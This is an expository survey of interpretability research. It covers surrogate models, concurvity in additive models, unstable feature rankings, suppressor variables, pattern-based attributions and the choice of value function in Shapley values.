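Leemann and colleagues propose a surrogate model that imitates attention, called SLALOM (Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model). Each token t has a value v(t), which is the output when the token stands alone, and an importance s(t), which determines its weight beside other tokens:

F(t₁, …, tₙ) = Σᵢ αᵢ v(tᵢ), where αᵢ = exp(s(tᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s(tⱼ))

They illustrate it with the outputs of a real four-layer BERT model:

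| Text | BERT's log-odds |
|---|---|
| perfect | 2.5 |
| perfect perfect | 2.5 |
| worst | −2.6 |
| worst worst | −2.5 |
| worst perfect | 0.0 |

Adding a second "perfect" after the first doesn't change the output, so an additive model must predict that adding "perfect" after "worst" doesn't change it either. It therefore predicts −2.6 for "worst perfect", the same as for "worst" alone. SLALOM takes its values from the one-word texts, 2.5 for "perfect" and −2.6 for "worst". If the two words are equally important, each has a weight of one half, and SLALOM predicts (2.5 − 2.6)/2 = −0.05, very close to the true output. If the importance of "worst" were higher by 1, its weight would rise to 0.73 and the prediction would fall to −1.2.

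Separate scores for value and importance can distinguish words that a single attribution would confuse. In one film review, "the" had a positive value but very low importance, so it would look favourable on its own but have almost no influence in a sentence.

To test SLALOM on real reviews, Leemann and colleagues deleted up to ten random tokens and used each explanation to predict the change in output. The more accurate version of SLALOM had a lower mean squared error than methods including LIME and SHAP, by up to 70% compared with the best of them. Part of the advantage may come from having two numbers per token. Deletion also changes the length of the text, and additive models have the most trouble with such changes. When the task was only to rank words by their influence, SLALOM did about as well as SHAP on film reviews and worse on one of the tests with restaurant reviews.

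SLALOM also has a limit that its formula makes easy to miss. The denominator of the weights is always positive, so the output is positive exactly when

Σᵢ exp(s(tᵢ)) v(tᵢ) > 0

This is a sum with one fixed number per word, so SLALOM divides texts into positive and negative just as a linear bag-of-words model does, and the same holds for any other threshold. It can't classify all four of "very good", "not bad", "very bad" and "not good" correctly, and it gives "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" the same score. Because its output is an average, two mildly positive words can't produce a strongly positive score. Its advantage over linear surrogates is that it better predicts how much the output changes when words are removed. Representing the effect of "not" on "good" requires a term for that combination, and methods such as SPEX and ProxySPEX search for such terms.

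## Why can equally accurate models give correlated features different effects?

Training selects a model for its predictions, and when features are correlated, many sets of effects give nearly the same predictions. The set a model learns can depend on chance details such as the random starting weights of a neural network. Two researchers can therefore train equally accurate models on the same table and draw different conclusions about which features matter.

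### Moving an effect from one curve to another

In a GAM, the cause is concurvity. Suppose that some function of x₁ equals a sum of functions of the other features in every case that occurs:

h₁(x₁) = h₂(x₂) + … + h_K(x_K)

Concurvity is perfect when h₁(x₁) = h₂(x₂) + … + h_K(x_K) holds exactly. Adding Δh₁ to any GAM's curve for x₁ and subtracting Δh₂, …, Δh_K from the curves for x₂, …, x_K then leaves the predictions unchanged, however large Δ is, because the changes cancel. More often the equation holds approximately, and moving effects between curves changes the predictions a little.

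The functions in the equation must not be constants. Raising one curve by 3 and lowering another by 3 leaves their sum unchanged, but centring every curve on zero rules out such shifts. Centring doesn't remove concurvity, because the functions that cancel can be centred too.

When two features are identical, f₁ can be any curve as long as f₂ makes up the difference. For example, if both features and the target equal x, a model with f₁(x) = x + 10 sin x and f₂(x) = −10 sin x is perfectly accurate. Someone who looked only at the plot of f₁ would see large waves that have no effect on any prediction.

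NeuralProphet is a forecasting model that adds a daily pattern to a weekly pattern. Both patterns are sums of regular waves, and a wave that repeats seven times a week is the same as one that repeats once a day. By default, the model uses only three weekly waves, which avoids this overlap. When Siems, Ditschuneit and colleagues (2023) allowed many more in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, the error fell from 0.385 to less than 0.005, but the two patterns developed rapid oscillations that cancelled each other.

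Equally accurate models can differ less in their feature effects when the features are only partly dependent. Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, derive a limit for a target that is a sum of two effects, one from each input. Let ρ be the highest correlation between any function of one input and any function of the other. The typical error in either effect is at most 1/√(1 − ρ²) times the typical error in the predictions, excluding noise that no model could predict. This factor is 1 for independent inputs, 2.3 for ρ = 0.9 and 7.1 for ρ = 0.99.

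Concurvity can also exist in a sample without existing in the population. A sufficiently flexible curve can pass through any values at the training points, so it can copy another feature's contribution there even if the two features are independent. Pfeuffer and colleagues note that more data can remove this kind of concurvity, but can't separate the effects of two features that are always identical.

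The curves can be quite reliable when data are plentiful and the dependence is moderate. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026) compares several ways of fitting additive models to the same benchmark and finds that their curves closely match, even though one method produces step-shaped curves and others produce smooth ones. It concludes that if two methods disagree where there are many data points, at least one of them has not finished converging, unless the features are strongly correlated.

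### Two accounts of the same data

Zhang and colleagues show how different the accounts can be with a simulation that has seven features. The target is

Y = 2X₁² + X₅³ + 2 sin(X₆) + noise

X₅ is X₃² plus a little noise, so X₅³ is nearly the same as X₃⁶. Neural additive models trained on X₁, X₅ and X₆ had an error of 0.528. With X₃ in place of X₅, the error was 0.539, and with all seven features it was 0.521. Each figure varied by about 0.01 between training runs.

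The noise in the target has a standard deviation of 0.5, so no model can have an error below 0.5. Replacing X₅ with X₃ would raise the lowest possible error only to about 0.5025. Telling the two models apart by accuracy would take a very large dataset.

The difference can still matter greatly to someone acting on the explanation. If X₃ were a patient's weight and X₅ a dose that doctors set mainly by weight, one model would predict the outcome from the dose and the other from the weight. Only the first would suggest that changing the dose might help. Zhang and colleagues recommend showing experts several good models, since experts may know which features are plausible causes.

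### Penalising curves that rise and fall together

Siems and colleagues try to make the choice during training. Their method minimises

prediction loss + λR

where R is the average size of the correlation between fᵢ(xᵢ) and fⱼ(xⱼ) over all pairs of features, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The reasoning is that uncorrelated contributions can't cancel. The variance of their sum is the sum of their variances, so the sum can only be constant if every contribution is constant.

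They first tested the penalty on data with two features, x₁ and x₂, where the target equals x₁. When the features were independent, the penalty made almost no difference. When they had a correlation of 0.9, the penalised models tended to select x₁, the correct feature. When they were identical, the models relied on one or the other depending on the training run.

On the California housing data, the penalty reduced the average correlation between contributions from about 0.2 to 0.05. The contributions of population and number of households, which had largely cancelled each other without the penalty, became small. The curve for median income, which is mostly uncorrelated with the other features, hardly changed. The importance of each feature also varied less across 60 training runs. But for correlated pairs such as longitude and latitude, the importance scores formed two clusters, because the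 more important feature of the pair differed between runs.

The penalty raised the average test error from 0.58 to 0.64. Siems and colleagues consider this loss of accuracy acceptable, but linear regression had an error of 0.728 on these data in experiments by Agarwal and colleagues. By that comparison, the penalty removed roughly 40% of the reduction in error that comes from fitting curves instead of straight lines.

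Siems and colleagues also repeated the simulation with seven features and report that the penalty identified the three that directly affect the target. The importance of X₅ rose from 0.043 to 0.088, and that of X₄ fell from 0.066 to 0.002. But the importance of X₂, which has no direct effect, also rose, from 0.053 to 0.070, which is not far below X₅.

One objection is that uncorrelated curves can still depend on each other. Suppose again that the target equals x and both features equal x, with x spread evenly between −1 and 1. The curves

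f₁(x) = x/2 + |x| and f₂(x) = x/2 − |x|

add up to x exactly, and their correlation is exactly zero. The penalty is therefore satisfied, but the first curve is V-shaped and the second is an upside-down V, while the target simply rises in a straight line. In their own experiment with identical features, Siems and colleagues found that the penalised curves had a clear nonlinear relationship. Zhang and colleagues found the same for features with a correlation of 0.9, and suggest a penalty that also detects nonlinear dependence.

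The true contributions of correlated features are often correlated themselves, a deeper problem that a stricter penalty would not solve. In the exam imagined by König and colleagues, where homework and studying add 4 points each, any two curves for these yes-or-no features have a correlation of 0.5 or −0.5 unless one of them is flat. If the loss is the mean squared error, flattening one curve is best once λ exceeds 6. The model then gives 6 points to homework and none to studying, or the reverse. The penalty also discourages using suppressor variables, which improve predictions by cancelling noise in another feature.

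Pfeuffer and colleagues analyse a stronger requirement, that a feature's contribution be uncorrelated with every function of the other input. They prove that the resulting contribution is always at least as close to the feature's residual effect as to its direct effect. The residual effect is what remains after subtracting everything the other input could predict. Meeting this requirement can remove real effects. For example, age-related brain changes may raise the risk of a disease, but a model that predicts the disease from brain scans would have to ignore them if its output had to be uncorrelated with age.

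Their alternative is to leave the effects correlated and estimate fewer numbers at once. They train a network on the scans, then use separate data to refit only its last layer together with a term for age. They tested this on predictions of heavy drinking, using data resampled to link drinking with age. The link reduced an ordinary network's accuracy on balanced data from about 0.70 to 0.62 (guessing scores 0.5), and the refit recovered most of the loss. If age could be read perfectly from every scan, though, this method couldn't separate the direct effects either.

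### Can any ranking of features survive retraining?

Many different models can have nearly equal accuracy. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) defines the Rashomon set of GAMs as all GAMs whose loss is at most a chosen threshold.

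Correlation widens the set of models with similar accuracy. Suppose two features each have a variance of 1 and a true weight of 1, and the noise also has a variance of 1. Changing a model's weights from 1 and 1 to 1.5 and 0.5 raises its mean squared error from 1 to 1.5 if the features are independent, but only to 1.05 if their correlation is 0.9.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider what this does to rankings of features by importance, for example by average absolute SHAP value. They define three properties that a user might want:

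- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever that model gives it a higher importance.
- A ranking is stable if it is the same for every model that training might produce.
- A ranking is complete if it puts one feature above the other in every pair.

They prove that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if equally good models order some pair of features in opposite ways. Suppose one model gives feature A higher importance than B, and another gives B higher importance than A. A complete ranking must rank one above the other, say A above B. If it is stable, it also ranks A above B for the second model. But to be faithful to the second model, it must rank B above A, which is a contradiction.

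The proof is so short because the premise already contains most of the conclusion. Caraker and colleagues defend the premise with a symmetry argument. If two features play interchangeable roles in the data, swapping them inside a trained model produces another model that is just as accurate, with the two importances exchanged. Training that treats all features alike is equally likely to produce either model, so either feature is equally likely to rank as the more important one.

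This argument doesn't depend on correlation. Two independent features with equal effects would also swap ranks between runs, but usually by a trivial margin. Correlation makes the differences between runs larger, so even features with somewhat different effects can swap ranks. In one experiment with features whose effects differed by 0.2, the order never changed at a correlation of 0.5, but changed in 48% of comparisons at 0.9. The exact correlation at which swaps begin is uncertain, because there were no changes at 0.9 for the same difference in a second experiment in the same paper.

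Real data also show that correlation alone does not make the importance ranking of two features unstable. In a breast cancer dataset, two measures of tumour size have a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and their order changed in 48% of comparisons between retrained models. Two other measurements have a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, and their order changed in only 2% of comparisons. In a set of consumer loans, a borrower's age and length of credit history have a correlation of 0.86, but age is about three times as important, and their order never changed.

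To find out how common instability is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets. They called a dataset unstable if, for at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5, more than 10% of the models ranked the two in the less common order. Fifty-two datasets (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among those with 20 or more.

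Their introduction describes this result as a change in the most important feature, but the survey counted any correlated pair, including pairs of unimportant features. They also call 68% a conservative lower bound, because 20 models are too few to detect many unstable pairs. But pairs can also be wrongly counted as unstable, and a dataset with many pairs is more likely to contain at least one such error. By their own calculation, a pair whose true rate is 5% has a 7.5% chance of exceeding the threshold. With 30 such pairs, the chance that at least one exceeds it is about 90% if the pairs are independent.

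Caraker and colleagues also looked at text, training a small language model five times to classify film reviews. They ranked neighbouring words by the attention each received, and 14.5% of the pairs were unstable, including "not" and "bad". They call the result preliminary because attention weights are not SHAP values. "Not" and "bad" also interact, so the result can't show that statistical dependence caused the instability.

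### Why boosted trees favour one feature

Most of these experiments used gradient boosting, which trains each new decision tree on the errors left by the earlier ones. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, argue that this sequential training gives a lasting advantage to whichever correlated feature the model happens to use first. The first tree removes some of the signal that both features carry, but the remaining errors still slightly favour the feature that tree used, so later trees tend to choose the same feature again.

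They tested this with five equally important features, each correlated at 0.9 with the others. The more trees a single model had, the more of the importance went to one feature. When they averaged separately trained models with the same total number of trees, this concentration did not grow.

Caraker and colleagues also give a formula for the size of the advantage. In their formula, the first feature's importance is 1/(1 − ρ²) times that of a correlated feature, where ρ is now the ordinary correlation between them. The formula depends on two axioms. One is that a feature's importance is proportional to the number of times the trees split on it. The other is that a model with T trees splits T/(2 − ρ²) times on the first feature and (1 − ρ²)T/(2 − ρ²) times on the other. Dividing the first count by the second gives the formula.

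The second axiom therefore contains nearly the whole result. The informal argument for it is that once the model has used one feature, only a fraction 1 − ρ² of the other's variance is new. Caraker and colleagues had a computer check the derivation, but that can't establish that real trees satisfy the axioms. They also measured the ratio of split counts directly:

| Correlation | Formula | Trees with one split | Trees of depth 3 | Trees of depth 6 |
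|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.32 | 1.26 | 1.67 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 1.42 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.99 | 1.30 | 1.90 |
| 0.95 | 10.26 | 2.16 | 1.32 | 2.03 |

The formula gives ratios that are far too high for strong correlations. Caraker and colleagues correct it to 1/(1 − αρ²), with α about 0.6 for trees with one split, because a single split captures only part of a feature's signal. The corrected ratio for these trees cannot exceed about 2.5, whereas the original grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1. The impossibility proof doesn't depend on either formula.

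### Averaging over retrained models

As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues propose training many models independently, computing the importance of each feature in every model, and averaging the results, a method they call DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP). This changes the explanation but not the model in use. In artificial data with correlations of 0.9, retraining reversed the order of importance in 18.7% of correlated pairs with single models, but only 3.7% with averages of 25 models.

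The full version of DASH varies the training settings and selects models that rely on different features. Much of the benefit comes from just retraining with different random seeds. Caraker and colleagues report that at a correlation of 0.9, both approaches had a stability score of about 0.98, compared with 0.958 for the best single model. A single model with as many trees as the whole collection did worst, at 0.938. On the breast cancer data, the full version scored 0.925, compared with 0.862 for plain retraining and only 0.376 for the best single model.

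Ranking very similar features consistently can require averaging over many retrained models. For the two measures of tumour size, averages of 25 models still ranked them in different orders 30% of the time. Caraker and colleagues report no disagreement for averages of 50, but they had only 50 models, so they could compute only one such average and had no second one to compare it with. Their formula implies that reducing disagreement to 5% would require averaging about 120 models.

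Averaging gives up completeness, meaning that it doesn't rank every pair of features. As the number of models grows, the average importances of two interchangeable features approach the same value, so the features should be reported as tied. With a limited number of models, the averages will still differ slightly, and sorting them would produce another arbitrary order. Caraker and colleagues therefore test whether each difference is larger than chance would explain, and treat the features as tied if it isn't.

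The average also describes a population of models instead of the one in use. Caraker and colleagues simulated loan applications with several correlated kinds of income and trained 25 models on them. For 43% of rejected applicants, the main reason for rejection depended on the model. Averaging gave each applicant one stable reason, but a lender would have used only one of the models. If that model relied on salary and ignored bonuses, an average that credited both would wrongly suggest that a larger bonus could have changed the decision. For purposes such as debugging a particular model, Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting its own SHAP values, with a warning that retraining could change them.

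## Why can a feature that predicts nothing receive a large effect?

Even when only one set of effects fits the data, those effects can mislead. A suppressor variable is unrelated to the target but can have a large weight even in the best possible model, because it cancels noise in another feature.

### Subtracting the noise

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give the standard example. One feature contains a signal s plus a disturbance d, and the other contains only the disturbance:

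x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

The target is s, which is independent of d. Since x₁ − x₂ = s, a linear model with weights 1 and −1 predicts the target perfectly. On its own, x₂ predicts the target no better than guessing, but someone who read the weights as importance would conclude that the two features matter equally.

A model with weights a and b outputs a·s + (a + b)d, which always equals s only if a = 1 and b = −1. Allowing curved effects adds no other solutions, as long as s and d can take any values. Retraining the model, averaging many models or collecting more data would therefore leave x₂ with its weight of −1, so this problem is different from the instability of correlated features.

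*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a medical case in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure also rises with age, so a model has to adjust each reading for age. Suppose the healthy level rises by half a point per year. A reading of 140 might then be 25 points too high for a 30-year-old but only 5 points too high for a 70-year-old. An accurate model subtracts half a point per year, so its curve for age slopes downwards. A doctor could easily take this to mean that age protects against the disease, even though the disease is equally common at all ages.

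Suppressors usually remove only part of the noise. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse a target that is either 1 or −1. The first feature is the target plus noise with standard deviation σ₁. The second is pure noise with standard deviation σ₂, and the two noises have a correlation of c. The best classifier checks whether

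x₁ − (cσ₁/σ₂)x₂

is positive. In one of their settings, c is 0.8 and the noise variances are 0.8 and 0.5, so the two weights are almost equal in size. Using x₁ alone would classify 87% of cases correctly, and x₂ alone would get 50%, but together they get 97%.

Wilming and colleagues point out that the suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature. This is partly due to units, since halving the numbers used to measure x₂ doubles its weight. It is fairer to compare how much each term varies across cases. In this problem, the suppressor's term can never vary more than the informative feature's. In the setting above it varies 53% as much, which is still a lot for a feature with no relationship to the target.

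### Activation patterns

In 2014, Haufe and others proposed a different way to read linear models, originally for brain recordings. Instead of a feature's weight, they report its activation pattern, which is

aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, ŷ) / Var(ŷ)

where ŷ is the model's output. This is the average change in the feature when the output rises by 1. In the standard example, ŷ = s, so

a₁ = Cov(s + d, s) / Var(s) = 1

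a₂ = Cov(d, s) / Var(s) = 0

The weights describe how to compute the signal from the features, while the pattern describes which features contain the signal. Gjølbye and colleagues imagine a model that predicts epilepsy from seizure activity measured by a probe in one brain region and uses a second probe, in an unaffected region, to cancel noise. Both probes have large weights, but only the first has a nonzero pattern.

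However, the pattern measures association with the model's output, which may differ from association with the target. Suppose s and d have the same variance and a poor model simply outputs x₁. Then a₂ = Cov(d, s + d) / Var(s + d) = 1/2, so the pattern gives importance to x₂, a feature that the model ignores and that is unrelated to the target. Training methods that shrink weights towards zero can cause a milder version of this problem, because they leave some of the noise in the output.

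### Which attribution methods give the suppressor importance?

Wilming and colleagues worked out what common methods report for the best classifier in their two-feature problem:

| Method | What it measures | Importance for the suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, LIME | Weights of the model or of a local linear imitation | Yes |
| Permutation importance | Increase in error after shuffling the feature | Yes |
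| Pixel flipping | Increase in error after deleting the feature | Yes |
| Partial dependence plot | Average output if every case had a given value of the feature | Yes |
| SHAP | Average change in expected output when the feature becomes known | Yes |
| Counterfactual explanation | Smallest change in the features that alters the decision | Yes |
| Activation pattern | Covariance of the feature with the output | No |
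| M-plot | Average output among cases that have a given value of the feature | No |
| FIRM | How much the M-plot's curve varies | No |

For the model x₁ − x₂, a partial dependence plot slopes down as x₂ increases, while an M-plot stays flat. The partial dependence plot sets x₂ to 3 in every case without changing x₁, which lowers the average output by 3 compared with setting x₂ to 0. The M-plot averages only over cases where x₂ is actually 3. In those cases x₁ is also 3 higher on average than in cases where x₂ is 0, so the average output is the same. SHAP gives the suppressor, x₂, importance under both of its usual rules for handling unknown features, including the one that takes dependence into account.

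Researchers often use pixel flipping to evaluate other attribution methods, assuming that deleting an important feature should make predictions worse. Deleting the suppressor x₂ from the standard example raises the mean squared error from zero to the variance of d, and shuffling it raises the error to twice that variance. A method that highlights the suppressor would therefore pass the test. Counterfactuals can also lead to strange advice. In the blood pressure example, the smallest change that makes the model predict good health would include making the patient older.

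### Background pixels as suppressors

The XAI-TRIS benchmark tests attribution methods on artificial images whose informative pixels are known. Gjølbye and colleagues use a version with 40,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels, each combining a noisy background with one or two tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from Tetris. In the simplest task, a T near the top left means one label and an L near the bottom right means the other. In the XOR task, every image contains both shapes, and the label depends jointly on whether each is brighter or darker than the background. In a third task, the shapes appear at random positions and rotations.

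Each task has one version with independent noise in every pixel and another with smoothed noise. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels share noise, as they share brightness in photographs. A pixel just outside the T then acts like x₂. It contains no part of the shape, but subtracting it from a pixel inside the T makes the shape clearer.

The correct explanation consists of the pixels in the shapes. One way to score a method is the earth mover's distance, which measures how far the importance it assigns would have to move across the image to match those pixels. *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that doesn't penalise a method for missing some of the correct pixels. This is sensible because a network may need only part of a T to recognise it.

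In tests on three kinds of neural network, popular explanation methods often failed to do significantly better than random importance scores or simple edge detectors. *EXACT* (2024), which presents a platform for benchmarks of this kind, attributes drops in performance to methods highlighting suppressor pixels.

Suppressors can't be the only cause of misplaced importance. Clark and colleagues describe an experiment with pictures of cats and dogs in which the training images had watermarks mostly on dogs, equally often on both animals, or on neither. When watermarks appeared in the test images, the attribution methods gave them substantial importance in all three cases. A network trained without watermarks can't have learned to use them to cancel noise. Clark and colleagues conclude that attribution methods respond to how visually prominent something is.

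### Extending patterns beyond linear models

The activation pattern in its original form only works for linear models. Clark and colleagues extend it to GAMs with a method called PatternGAM, which replaces each feature in the formula by the value of its curve:

aᵢ = Cov(fᵢ(xᵢ), g(ŷ)) / Var(g(ŷ))

Here g is the link function. In the standard example, f₂(x₂) = −x₂, which is uncorrelated with the output, so the suppressor again gets zero.

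Curves can have very different scales, which makes these numbers hard to compare. PatternGAM therefore also fits a logistic regression that predicts the target from one curve's values alone, and reports the rescaled curve

bᵢfᵢ(xᵢ) + dᵢ

where bᵢ and dᵢ are the fitted slope and constant. For a pure suppressor, bᵢ is zero and the curve becomes flat. The standard deviation of the rescaled curve across the data can then serve as the feature's importance.

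Rescaling can also reverse a curve's slope. Suppose x₂ contains a little of the signal, so that x₂ = d + 0.2s. The perfect model is now 1.25x₁ − 1.25x₂, which gives x₂ a negative weight even though high values of x₂ go with high values of the target. Here bᵢ is negative, so the rescaled curve for x₂ slopes upwards.

Clark and colleagues report that PatternGAM did significantly better on XAI-TRIS than popular attribution methods and the usual reading of GAM curves. They also applied it to COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending by criminal defendants, and to MIMIC-IV, a collection of hospital records, where the task was to predict death. In the hospital data they distinguish three roles that a GAM's curves alone would not reveal. One feature predicts death by itself, but the model uses it little when the other features are available. Another is a classical suppressor with no information about death.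 A third is somewhat informative, but the model uses it in the opposite direction, like x₂ in the last example. Nobody knows the true roles of features in real records, so these case studies illustrate the method but don't test whether it is right.

PatternGAM can change a curve's height and direction but not its shape, so it doesn't solve the problem of concurvity. In the example of two identical features from the discussion of penalties, the target equals x and the GAM has the curves x/2 + |x| and x/2 − |x|. Predicting the target from the first curve by ordinary regression gives a slope of exactly 1, so the rescaled curve keeps its V shape even though the target rises in a straight line.

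For models that are not additive, Gjølbye and colleagues propose PatternLocal. It first approximates the model around one input with a linear model, for example using LIME. It then weights real training examples by how close they are to the input and computes the covariance of each feature with the linear model's output. The method doesn't use the true label because covariance with the label would describe the task rather than the model.

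They illustrate this with an interaction and a suppressor in the same problem:

x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d, x₃ = d

The label is the sign of s₁s₂, and a model can recover it from (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃). Near any one input, the best linear approximation gives x₁, x₂ and x₃ weights proportional to s₂, s₁ and s₁ − s₂, so LIME usually gives the suppressor x₃ some importance. But the covariance of x₃ with the approximation's output is proportional to s₂ − s₁ + (s₁ − s₂), which is zero.

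This calculation assumes that the features vary together near the input as they do in the whole dataset. In a very small neighbourhood, the examples are spread almost equally in all directions, so the covariances between features become negligible. The pattern then approaches the original weights, and the suppressor regains its importance. On XAI-TRIS, PatternLocal consistently did better than the other methods, but Gjølbye and colleagues tuned every method's settings on benchmark images. Users can't do this with real photographs, because they don't know which pixels are informative.

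### Is it wrong to give a suppressor importance?

Haufe and colleagues argue that, for most purposes people have in mind, attribution methods should have the statistical association property, meaning that they give importance only to features associated with the target. A method without this property might give importance to age when age is unrelated to a disease. A doctor who knows that age is irrelevant might then reject a good model because it uses age, and a scientist might waste time investigating age as a cause.

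The opposing argument is that the model does use x₂, so an accurate description of the model should include it. Haufe and colleagues cite an axiom that implies this, called sensitivity, under which a feature must receive importance if two inputs differ only in that feature and the model gives them different outputs. The model x₁ − x₂ gives 0 when both features are 1 and gives 1 when x₂ changes to 0, so sensitivity requires importance for x₂. The statistical association property forbids this, so no attribution method can satisfy both requirements for this model.

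They conflict because they measure different things. If a clerk enters a 30-year-old patient's age as 70, the blood pressure model's output falls by 20 points. If the patient actually gets 40 years older, blood pressure also rises by 20 points, so the output stays the same. The weight on age matters to someone worried about data errors, but it would mislead someone who wants to know who gets the disease.

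Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may only want to know which features a model uses, so as to discard the rest. A pattern of zero does not show that a feature can be discarded, since discarding the suppressor in the two-feature problem above would reduce accuracy from 97% to 87%.

Their hiring example shows why both answers may be necessary. A model that gives weight to an applicant's sex may be using it to predict job performance or to remove the influence of sex from other features. We can't tell which from the weight alone. Even in the second case, two applicants who differ only in their recorded sex get different scores, and a regulator may care about that too.

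XAI-TRIS takes one side in this dispute by scoring importance given to a background pixel as an error, even if the network relies on that pixel. A method with a low score is therefore a poor guide to where the shapes are, but it may still describe the network correctly.

### Features that are informative only in combination

Martin and Haufe (2026) point out in *cc-Shapley* that judging each feature by its own association with the target misses features that matter only together. In XOR, for example, the target can be written as the product x₁x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent and each is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The product is −1 when the features differ and 1 when they match, but both features have a pattern of zero. A strict reading of the statistical association property would therefore count any importance given to them as a false positive. Yet the XOR task in XAI-TRIS treats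 both shapes as important.

Like these features, a suppressor is uninformative alone and informative once another feature is known. In the standard suppressor example, this happens because the features are dependent, even though the function is additive. Here the features are independent, and it happens because the function contains an interaction.

Real problems can contain both, and Martin and Haufe argue that telling them apart requires knowing what causes what. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a glucose test for diabetes, and both diabetes and carbohydrates raise the reading. With the numbers they assume, a patient with a reading of 135 has about a 66% chance of having diabetes after eating 60 grams of carbohydrate, but only 7% after eating 80 grams, because the larger breakfast accounts for more of the reading. Ordinary Shapley values therefore make it look as if a big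 breakfast lowers the chance of diabetes.

Their alternative, cc-Shapley, measures how much breakfast would reveal about diabetes if someone set the glucose level to a chosen value instead of observing it. Breakfast would then reveal nothing, so it gets zero importance. The glucose reading still gets credit for being more informative when breakfast is known. In the example where the target is x₁x₂, both features keep their importance, because setting one of them doesn't stop the other from affecting the target.

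The method requires a diagram of the causal relations between all the features, which usually takes expert knowledge to draw. It also requires fitting separate models for many combinations of features. Martin and Haufe add that each feature must mean the same thing throughout the dataset, so the method can't be applied directly to the pixels of ordinary photographs.

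## How does correlation between inputs change Shapley values?

SHAP reveals a case's feature values one at a time and credits each feature with the change in the expected output. A model can't run on only some of its inputs, so calculating the expected output requires a rule for handling the features that are still unknown. The two common rules agree when the features are independent, but they can give very different attributions for the same prediction when features are correlated.

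### The formula and the two rules

Let v(S) be the output to expect when only the features in the set S are known. The function v is called the value function. With d features in total, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the features in S come before i. The second is the change in the expected output when feature i becomes known. With two features there are two orders, each with weight one half.

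Lloyd Shapley published the formula in 1953 as a way to divide the gains of a group of cooperating players. Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction*, restate the four conditions that together only this formula satisfies. The shares add up to the total, players with identical contributions get identical shares, a player who contributes nothing gets nothing, and the shares in a sum of two games are the sums of the shares. These conditions take v as given and don't determine how to obtain it from a model. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, argue that the formula's uniqueness means little, because each choice of v leads to its own "unique" attributions.

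The two common choices are:

- Marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]. The unknown features come from the data without regard to the known ones.
- Conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. The unknown features come from their distribution given the known ones.

Suppose a model uses height and weight, and we know only that someone is 190 cm tall. The marginal rule averages the output over the weights of everyone in the data, and the conditional rule averages it over the weights of people who are 190 cm tall. Many papers call the first rule interventional and the second observational.

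### A model that ignores one feature

Take the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which ignores x₂. Both features are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Someone who knows only x₂ should then expect x₁ to be 0.8x₂. The value functions are:

| Known features | Marginal v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | x₁ | x₁ |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.8x₂ |
| Both | x₁ | x₁ |

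Under the marginal rule, learning x₂ never changes the expected output, so φ₁ = x₁ and φ₂ = 0. Under the conditional rule,

φ₁ = ½(x₁ − 0) + ½(x₁ − 0.8x₂) = x₁ − 0.4x₂

φ₂ = ½(0.8x₂ − 0) + ½(x₁ − x₁) = 0.4x₂

For two cases in which the model outputs 1, this gives:

| Case (x₁, x₂) | Marginal values | Conditional values |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 and 0 | 0.6 and 0.4 |
| (1, −1) | 1 and 0 | 1.4 and −0.4 |

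In the first case, x₂ gets credit because knowing it makes the expected output high. In the second, knowing that x₂ = −1 makes the expected output −0.8. Learning x₁ after x₂ then raises the expected output by 1.8, and learning x₁ first raises it by 1, so the attribution of x₁ is the average, 1.4. The same value of x₁ has an attribution of 0.6 in the first case and 1.4 in the second, although the model uses it in exactly the same way.

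### Interactions that come from the data

Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, explain where this variation comes from. They show that each value function corresponds to one way of splitting the model into a constant, one-feature effects and interactions. For two features the parts are

f₁ = v({1}) − v(∅)

f₂ = v({2}) − v(∅)

f₁₂ = v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅)

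where v(∅) is the expected output when nothing is known. The interaction f₁₂ is whatever the two separate effects leave out. Larger sets of features get their own terms in the same way, and the Shapley value is

φᵢ = fᵢ + ½ (all pair terms with i) + ⅓ (all triple terms with i) + … + (1/d) (the term for all d features)

A Shapley value divides every interaction evenly among the features involved. In the AND of two independent features, each feature has an effect of 1/4 by itself and gets half of the 1/4 interaction, for a total of 3/8. Bordt and von Luxburg add that a feature can take part in several interactions and still get zero, if interactions with opposite signs cancel.

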